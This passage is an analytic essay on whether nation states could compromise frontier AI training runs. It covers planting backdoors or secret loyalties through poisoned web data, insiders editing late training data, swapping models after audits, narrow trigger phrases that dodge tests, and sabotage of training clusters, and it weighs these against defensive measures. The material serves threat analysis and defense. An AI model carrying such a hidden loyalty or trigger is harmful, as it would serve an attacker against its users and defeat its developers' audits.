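The most capable states might be able to compromise a training run at a frontier lab. They would need to get into the lab and plant a backdoor, and each step looks possible. Neither the Institute for Security and Technology nor Anthropic thinks that frontier labs can yet reliably stop these states. Miyazono argues in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that every stage of AI development is vulnerable, and Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors technically feasible today.

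Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoning a model takes different skills from breaking into a network or running an espionage operation, and that specialists in one rarely know how to do the other. A large intelligence service can employ both kinds of specialist, so needing both would slow a state less than it would slow a small group.

Those who think defenders have the advantage focus on what happens after the attacker gets in. A change made in the ninth month of a year's training has to survive three more months of updates and then the developer's tests. The attacker can't easily rehearse this, because few others have a model of that size. The defender can also add more training or new tests after the attacker has committed to a method. Forethought suggests that defenders plant several known passwords in a model and then train them all out, in the hope that an unknown one disappears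 too. Huang and colleagues' experiments with small models give that idea some support.

A backdoor also has to activate often enough to be useful. Banerjee thinks a coding model that inserted flaws into all American software might well be caught before release. One that reacted only to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only code containing that phrase. This tradeoff limits broad attacks more than targeted ones, since a state that had already gained access to a company's code could add the phrase itself.

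*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secretly loyal model also gives testers something definite to look for, because it serves a specific person or organization. They could, for example, test how the model treats each plausible beneficiary. Banerjee and Aarne add that a government could buy models from several developers and have them check one another, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one lab.

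The two sides disagree most directly about testing. Forethought thinks that audits of a model's behavior could probably catch a secret loyalty today. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that evade such audits. Both may be right, because Forethought mainly considers a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, while the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiments appeared only under specific conditions. An attacker who wants only a narrow loyalty is therefore more likely to succeed than one who wants a model to serve a cause in every situation.

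The defenders' advantages also depend heavily on when the attacker acts. Poisoned web text enters early, so its effects must survive all the later training and testing. An employee who alters the last round of training data avoids most of that training, and someone who swaps the model after its audit avoids the tests as well. A state that can recruit such an employee or take over their account has a much better chance than one that can only put documents on the web.

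Sabotage is easier still, because it doesn't have to last. Banerjee and Aarne think it quite plausible that a state in an AI race would introduce bugs into a rival's training infrastructure to slow the rival down. Large clusters break down so often that engineers could spend weeks treating such a bug as an ordinary fault. The attacker would then have achieved the delay, even if the finished model were sound.
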